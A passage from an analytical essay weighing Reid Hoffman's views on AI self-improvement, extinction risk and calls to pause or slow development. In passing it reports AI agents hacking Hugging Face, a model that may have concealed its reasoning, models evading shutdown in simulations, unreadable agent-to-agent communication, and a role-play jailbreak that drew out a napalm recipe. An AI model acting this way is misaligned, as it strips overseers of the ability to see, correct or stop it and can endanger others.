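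In the January interview he was willing to weaken that test too. He thought people might let AI agents communicate in ways humans cannot read, because the agents would coordinate and learn so much faster. He called this "super scary in some ways" and said people would have to work on making the boundaries safe. The Hugging Face hack suggests that people would lose a way to investigate what agents have done. They could work out what had happened in that case because the agents had exchanged tens of thousands of readable messages about their actions, often with their reasoning.

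### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In 2023 Hoffman said these questions were far in the future, "through enough of a fog". By autumn 2026 some AI labs were publishing measurements.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. This is good evidence that AI can do part of AI research, but not that it does 46% of OpenAI's research, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and much of their work takes longer than four hours.

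Google DeepMind's report that October was more favorable to Hoffman's view. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

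One explanation is that writing code was never the slow part. Another is that AI did help, but the research got harder at about the same rate, so progress stayed level. The second would support Hoffman more, because diminishing returns would have canceled out the help.

A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Things may have changed quickly, or he may have been using the term loosely for any use of AI in building AI. For now, the October report is stronger evidence because it included numbers.

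The best evidence against Hoffman concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track its "loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published its record of loss, measured on its own code. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

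At least at OpenAI, returns were not shrinking as a skeptic would expect. But the record does not show how much of the change came from AI. Human researchers may have had good ideas, or the company may have found better training data. The acceleration is also less than a year old, and a model can get better at predicting code without getting better at research.

These results partly confirm the first premise. The second is plausible, but the labs' evidence conflicts. The third is still open, though METR's calculation makes it more likely than it looked a year earlier. Hoffman's doubt about a sudden leap is still reasonable, but he can no longer base it on uncertainty about how AI will develop.

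### Whether there would be time to steer

The fourth premise, that capability jumps before institutions can react, matters most for Hoffman's advice. He told Greenberg that people "will know how to reason and steer much better as we get closer", so they should keep going and keep asking questions. This is sensible if the warning signs come well before the danger, but by definition they don't in a fast takeoff. His advice therefore depends on the premise being false and isn't a separate reason to think it is.

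The autumn's measurements support Hoffman a little on this point, because they are warning signs that arrived before any leap. But they may not leave much time to respond. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months after Hoffman's latest remarks, and many laws take longer than that to pass.

Steering also requires someone to decide in advance which results would justify changing course. A lab might agree to stop and seek outside review once most of its code changes needed no human involvement, or once its agents could run a whole research project unaided. Hoffman said in 2023 that people should be asking how to measure whether the bad scenario was coming true, and how to change the outcome if it was. The labs now have some of those measurements, but when he discussed self-improvement again in January 2026, he named no result that would make him want to stop.

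## How he weighs extinction risk and calls to slow down

Hoffman has never put a number on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He came closest in June 2023, when Greenberg remarked on Clearer Thinking that one person might accept a 10% chance of disaster while another would never board a plane with those odds. Hoffman replied that before Hiroshima, physicists had warned President Truman of a 1% chance that the atomic bomb would melt the Earth's crust. He said he would not have taken that risk if he had believed the figure, but he guessed that Truman did not believe it.

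He had the history wrong. Before the July 1945 test, the atomic bomb's designers worried it might set the atmosphere on fire, but their calculations convinced them it would not. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI.

It is hard to infer Hoffman's estimate of AI's risk from his support for building it. His remark might suggest that he thinks the risk is below 1%, since he would refuse a 1% risk he believed in. But he also thinks refusing is useless, because someone else will always consider the risk worth taking, so he wants the people most concerned about safety to build it first. That argument could hold whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

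### "Very remote", "above zero", "genuine"

In January 2025 he told Marketplace that killer robots arising by accident were a "very remote possibility". The same week, Liedtke asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer who sees the technology as a threat to humanity. Hoffman said he compares many risks with driving to the airport and does not worry much about those of a similar size. He added that an existential risk would deserve more effort to guard against.

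This standard is stricter than it sounds. Hoffman had told Greenberg that cars kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, or roughly one resident in 8,500. Over 30 years, that is about a third of 1%, and the risk from a single drive to the airport is far lower. Anyone who applied his standard and put AI's extinction risk at even 1% would have to worry.

Late in 2025 he discussed the subject with Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and regards the race to build AI as an existential threat. Hoffman said the chance that Raskin was right was "above zero", which he found stunning. But he rejected a 60% chance of extinction, a figure he attributed to Hinton, and said only a massive asteroid on a collision course would justify a number like that.

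Hinton's usual public figure is much lower than 60%. On BBC radio in December 2024, he gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. He has also said that his estimate would be above 50% if he made no allowance for colleagues who are less worried, and Hoffman may have been thinking of that. Hoffman did not say whether he also rejects 10%, which is harder to dismiss and would still be reason enough for drastic action.

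By September 2026, Hoffman was raising the danger himself, writing in *AI for All Americans* that there is "genuine existential risk" and that it is "genuinely complicated". He mentioned researchers who had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic over it, and argued that companies cannot warn people about their lives and then ask them to welcome AI on faith. His tone was very different in December 2023, when Fortune (2023) quoted him saying that people should pay attention to the risks but the important thing was "to not fumble the future".

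His emphasis has clearly changed, though he may have believed throughout that the risk is small but real, a belief that fits all these statements. They also concern different things: robots that turn deadly by accident, the race Raskin described, and existential risk in general.

In a 2025 review of *Superagency* republished by Asia Times, Urban Lehner complained that the book never says how serious the risk of a Terminator scenario is, and doubted that innovation alone could contain it. Hoffman and Beato argue that innovation often serves the purpose of regulation. Hand-cranking cars broke many wrists and jaws until Charles Kettering invented the electric starter in 1911, and competition between carmakers helped it spread. But that worked because drivers survived their injuries and could buy a better car, whereas nobody would survive extinction to correct the mistake that caused it.

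### Weighing AI against other dangers

Hoffman prefers to consider how AI affects all the dangers humanity faces together. In a 2025 interview quoted in *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, he said killer robots would be a serious problem if they were the only threat, but that humanity already faces pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. He told Marketplace that he could think of nothing but AI that would be fast enough to detect a pandemic much worse than Covid-19, analyze it and create vaccines. By that reasoning, holding AI back for fear of killer robots would make a pandemic more dangerous.

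Looking at the total is sensible, and a little arithmetic shows what the argument needs. If several risks are independent and have probabilities r1, r2, r3 and so on, the chance that at least one of them strikes is:

1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)(1 − r3)…

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose that over the next 30 years the risk of extinction from pandemics is 3% and two other risks are 1% each. The total is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 4.9%. Now suppose AI cuts the pandemic risk to 1% but adds a risk of its own:

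| AI's own risk | Total risk with AI | Compared with 4.9% without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.5% | Lower |
| 1% | 3.9% | Lower |
| 2% | 4.9% | About the same |
| 5% | 7.8% | Higher |
| 10% | 12.7% | Higher |

AI lowers the total risk only if its own risk is below about 2%. Even if it removed the other three dangers completely, its own risk would have to stay below 4.9%. So the argument works for someone who already believes that AI's risk is small, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

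The risks are probably not independent either, because knowledge that speeds up vaccine development could also help someone design a pathogen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September 2026 that the company had just reported on people misusing AI to try to develop biological weapons. 龙 describes the interview in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

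Hoffman acknowledges this danger. According to a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026), he told the Washington Post that month that AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also with cyberdefense and vaccines. In the subtitle of his July 2026 essay *Asymmetric Cyber Warfare is Here*, he wrote that AI "helps attackers first and defenders second" and that the dangerous years in between have already begun. If biology follows the same pattern, AI will raise the risk of a pandemic before lowering it.

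Another problem is that the comparison is between AI and no AI, while most of the current debate is about how fast to build it. In the invented example, a 3% pandemic risk over 30 years is about 0.1% a year, and a 1% risk is about 0.03% a year. Getting AI's protection a year later would add about 0.07 percentage points of risk. Considering only extinction risk, the delay would be worth it if it cut AI's own risk from 2% to 1.9%.

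Hoffman told Greenberg that every month of delay in providing AI medical assistants and tutors means more suffering for people who have no doctor or decent school. This is a better reason for speed than the pandemic argument. But he says current technology is already good enough to put a medical assistant on every phone, so a slowdown limited to the most powerful new models would not have to delay those assistants.

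### The case against a pause

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hoffman contacted friends who supported a pause with what he called a simple syllogism: the people who care about AI's effects on society will stop, the others will carry on, and the lead will pass to those who care less. That September, Prakash (2023) reported in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’* that he had also called such demands "anti-humanist".

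The institute published another statement in October 2025, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hoffman responded two weeks later in *Reid riffs on NVIDIA's chips, China’s AI ambitions* (2025), an episode of his podcast Possible, arguing that safety and progress have to advance together. He was blunter with Raskin and called pause letters "frankly dumb". He said the people who write them imagine that all or nearly all developers will slow down at the same time, and that this will not happen. He added that the race is not only with China, because some American developers would keep going too.

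This is a strong objection to a voluntary appeal, which only conscientious developers would heed. But the 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition. Hoffman can doubt that governments would enforce such rules, but his argument does not apply to a rule that also stops careless developers.

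It also leaves out the size of the lead. Greenberg guessed that openly available models might be six months to a year behind the best ones. If careful developers were a year ahead, they could stop for six months to work on safety and still be in front. But a developer whose closest rivals were only weeks behind could not do this alone.

Hoffman also assumes that the careful developers are in the lead. Greenberg told him that the most worried people see building the technology at all as a sign of too little concern. Hoffman replied that many who warn loudest about safety are also building it, often with "messiah complexes", and that he trusts people who consult others and build in safeguards. That preference is reasonable, but outsiders may struggle to tell the two groups apart. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused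 the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Raskin's reply is more fundamental. He invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a user reaches the end of a page, and he learned from how social media used it that "incentives eat intentions". In his view, inventors can shape how people use their work only briefly before competition takes over. If he is right, putting careful people in the lead does not help for long, because staying there pushes them to be less careful. Hoffman accepted the principle, adding only that it applies at scale, or over time. That concession weakens his own case considerably, because the leading AI companies now operate at enormous scale.

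Raskin thought simply pausing was too narrow a choice, and wanted developers to coordinate so that they no longer gained by cutting corners. He also said that people who talk of beating China assume the winner will get a weapon it can control, which nobody has shown. Hoffman answered that people will always form groups and compete, so critics should suggest steps that improve the odds within the race. They agreed on one such step, a law requiring large technology companies to answer a set list of questions about how their products affect people. Hoffman wanted auditors to check the answers.

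If all the main developers slowed down together and inspectors could verify it, Hoffman's syllogism would no longer work, because the careless would have slowed down too. He would have to argue instead that countries will never agree to this or that inspections would cost too much. Rivals do sometimes agree to inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their missile sites under a 1987 treaty.

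At a New York Times event in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). How much surveillance it would require depends on what inspectors would have to find. Training the most capable models takes huge data centers full of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. But as methods improve, smaller sites would be enough, and inspectors would have to search more places. A joint slowdown lasting a few years would therefore be much easier to police than a permanent ban.

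### Are larger models safer?

In 2023 Hoffman claimed that larger models are easier to align. This gave him another reason to go faster, since reaching larger models sooner would make AI safer. His discussion with Greenberg was mostly about getting models to refuse bad requests. Greenberg described a user who got ChatGPT to give a napalm recipe by asking it to play a grandmother who used to read such recipes at bedtime. Hoffman expected larger models to be harder to fool this way, and pointed out that people could already find napalm recipes on Google.

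Greenberg replied that besides supplying a recipe for a bomb, a smarter model could help someone find the ingredients and fix problems while building it. A model with access to online accounts could order everything and hide what it was for. If failures became ten times rarer but each did a hundred times more damage, the expected harm would still be ten times greater.

The most worrying evidence from 2026 concerns a different kind of failure, in which a model acts against its own developer. In August, the AI podcast Limitless discussed OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company was concerned partly about a model that reportedly showed signs of misalignment and may have concealed its thoughts. Amodei told CBS that a powerful enough model could get around attempts to shut it down, and that this had already happened in simulations. The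 Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents was another such failure.

All this happened with models far more capable than GPT-4. They may well understand what people want better than GPT-4 did, but they still do not reliably do it. Concealment would also make safety harder to measure, because developers could see fewer failures while the real number stayed the same or rose.

A model's size also doesn't help much if someone can remove its safeguards. Hoffman made this point in 2023, when he opposed releasing the strongest models for anyone to download and retrain. Lichtenberg reports that on stage at a Fortune conference in December 2026, Hoffman discussed a cyberattack that had heated supermarket refrigerators across France two months earlier. He told the magazine's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that the attackers had probably used models stripped of their safety limits. France blamed hackers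 tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but Iran denies the accusation.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow development of more powerful models, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who would work inside the labs and watch how they train and run models. Other companies would accept evaluators too, and then agree on safety standards and perhaps on how often to release new models, with the government taking part.

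The CBS interviewer asked whether inspectors could keep up with such fast-changing technology. Amodei replied that the inspectors could say how fast they were able to go, which might help set the speed limit. He opposed a complete ban because it would mean giving up medical breakthroughs. His father had died of hepatitis C a few years before a new drug raised the cure rate from about 40% to 95%.

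Hoffman's essay came out four days after Amodei's call. He described the plan as a "serious attempt to reconcile technological leadership with safety" and said Altman's agreement showed that collaboration was possible. His main complaint was that the plan did not explain how AI's benefits would reach ordinary Americans. He still rejected a moratorium, which he said would depend on "unrealistic, global cooperation" and give more power to hostile countries such as China.

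His view of slowing down had changed, whether or not his estimate of the risk had. A year earlier he had told Raskin that rivals would not slow down together, and now he was praising two of them for saying they should. Careful developers would lose less of their lead by slowing down than by stopping, so he can consistently prefer slowing down. But careless developers would still gain ground, and he did not explain why his syllogism rules out a pause but not a slowdown. He also has money in both companies, and their leaders' plan threatens those investments less than a ban would.

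In December he again argued against slowing down. In the same conversation with Shontell, he said that people hope to predict the future perfectly by slowing down, but "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities."

He is right that waiting alone teaches people little about AI that does not exist yet, but under Amodei's plan evaluators would be studying existing models. Hoffman's preferred method, releasing a product and learning from how people use it, also takes time. If it takes six months to find a model's main faults and a stronger model comes out every three months, developers will always be two models behind. If a new model comes out once a year, they can learn from each before releasing the next.

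His view of cyberattacks also supports a slower pace. If AI helps attackers before it helps defenders, spacing out new capabilities gives defenders more time to catch up. Hoffman would rather put more computing power into defense, which should help, but developers could do that and also slow down.
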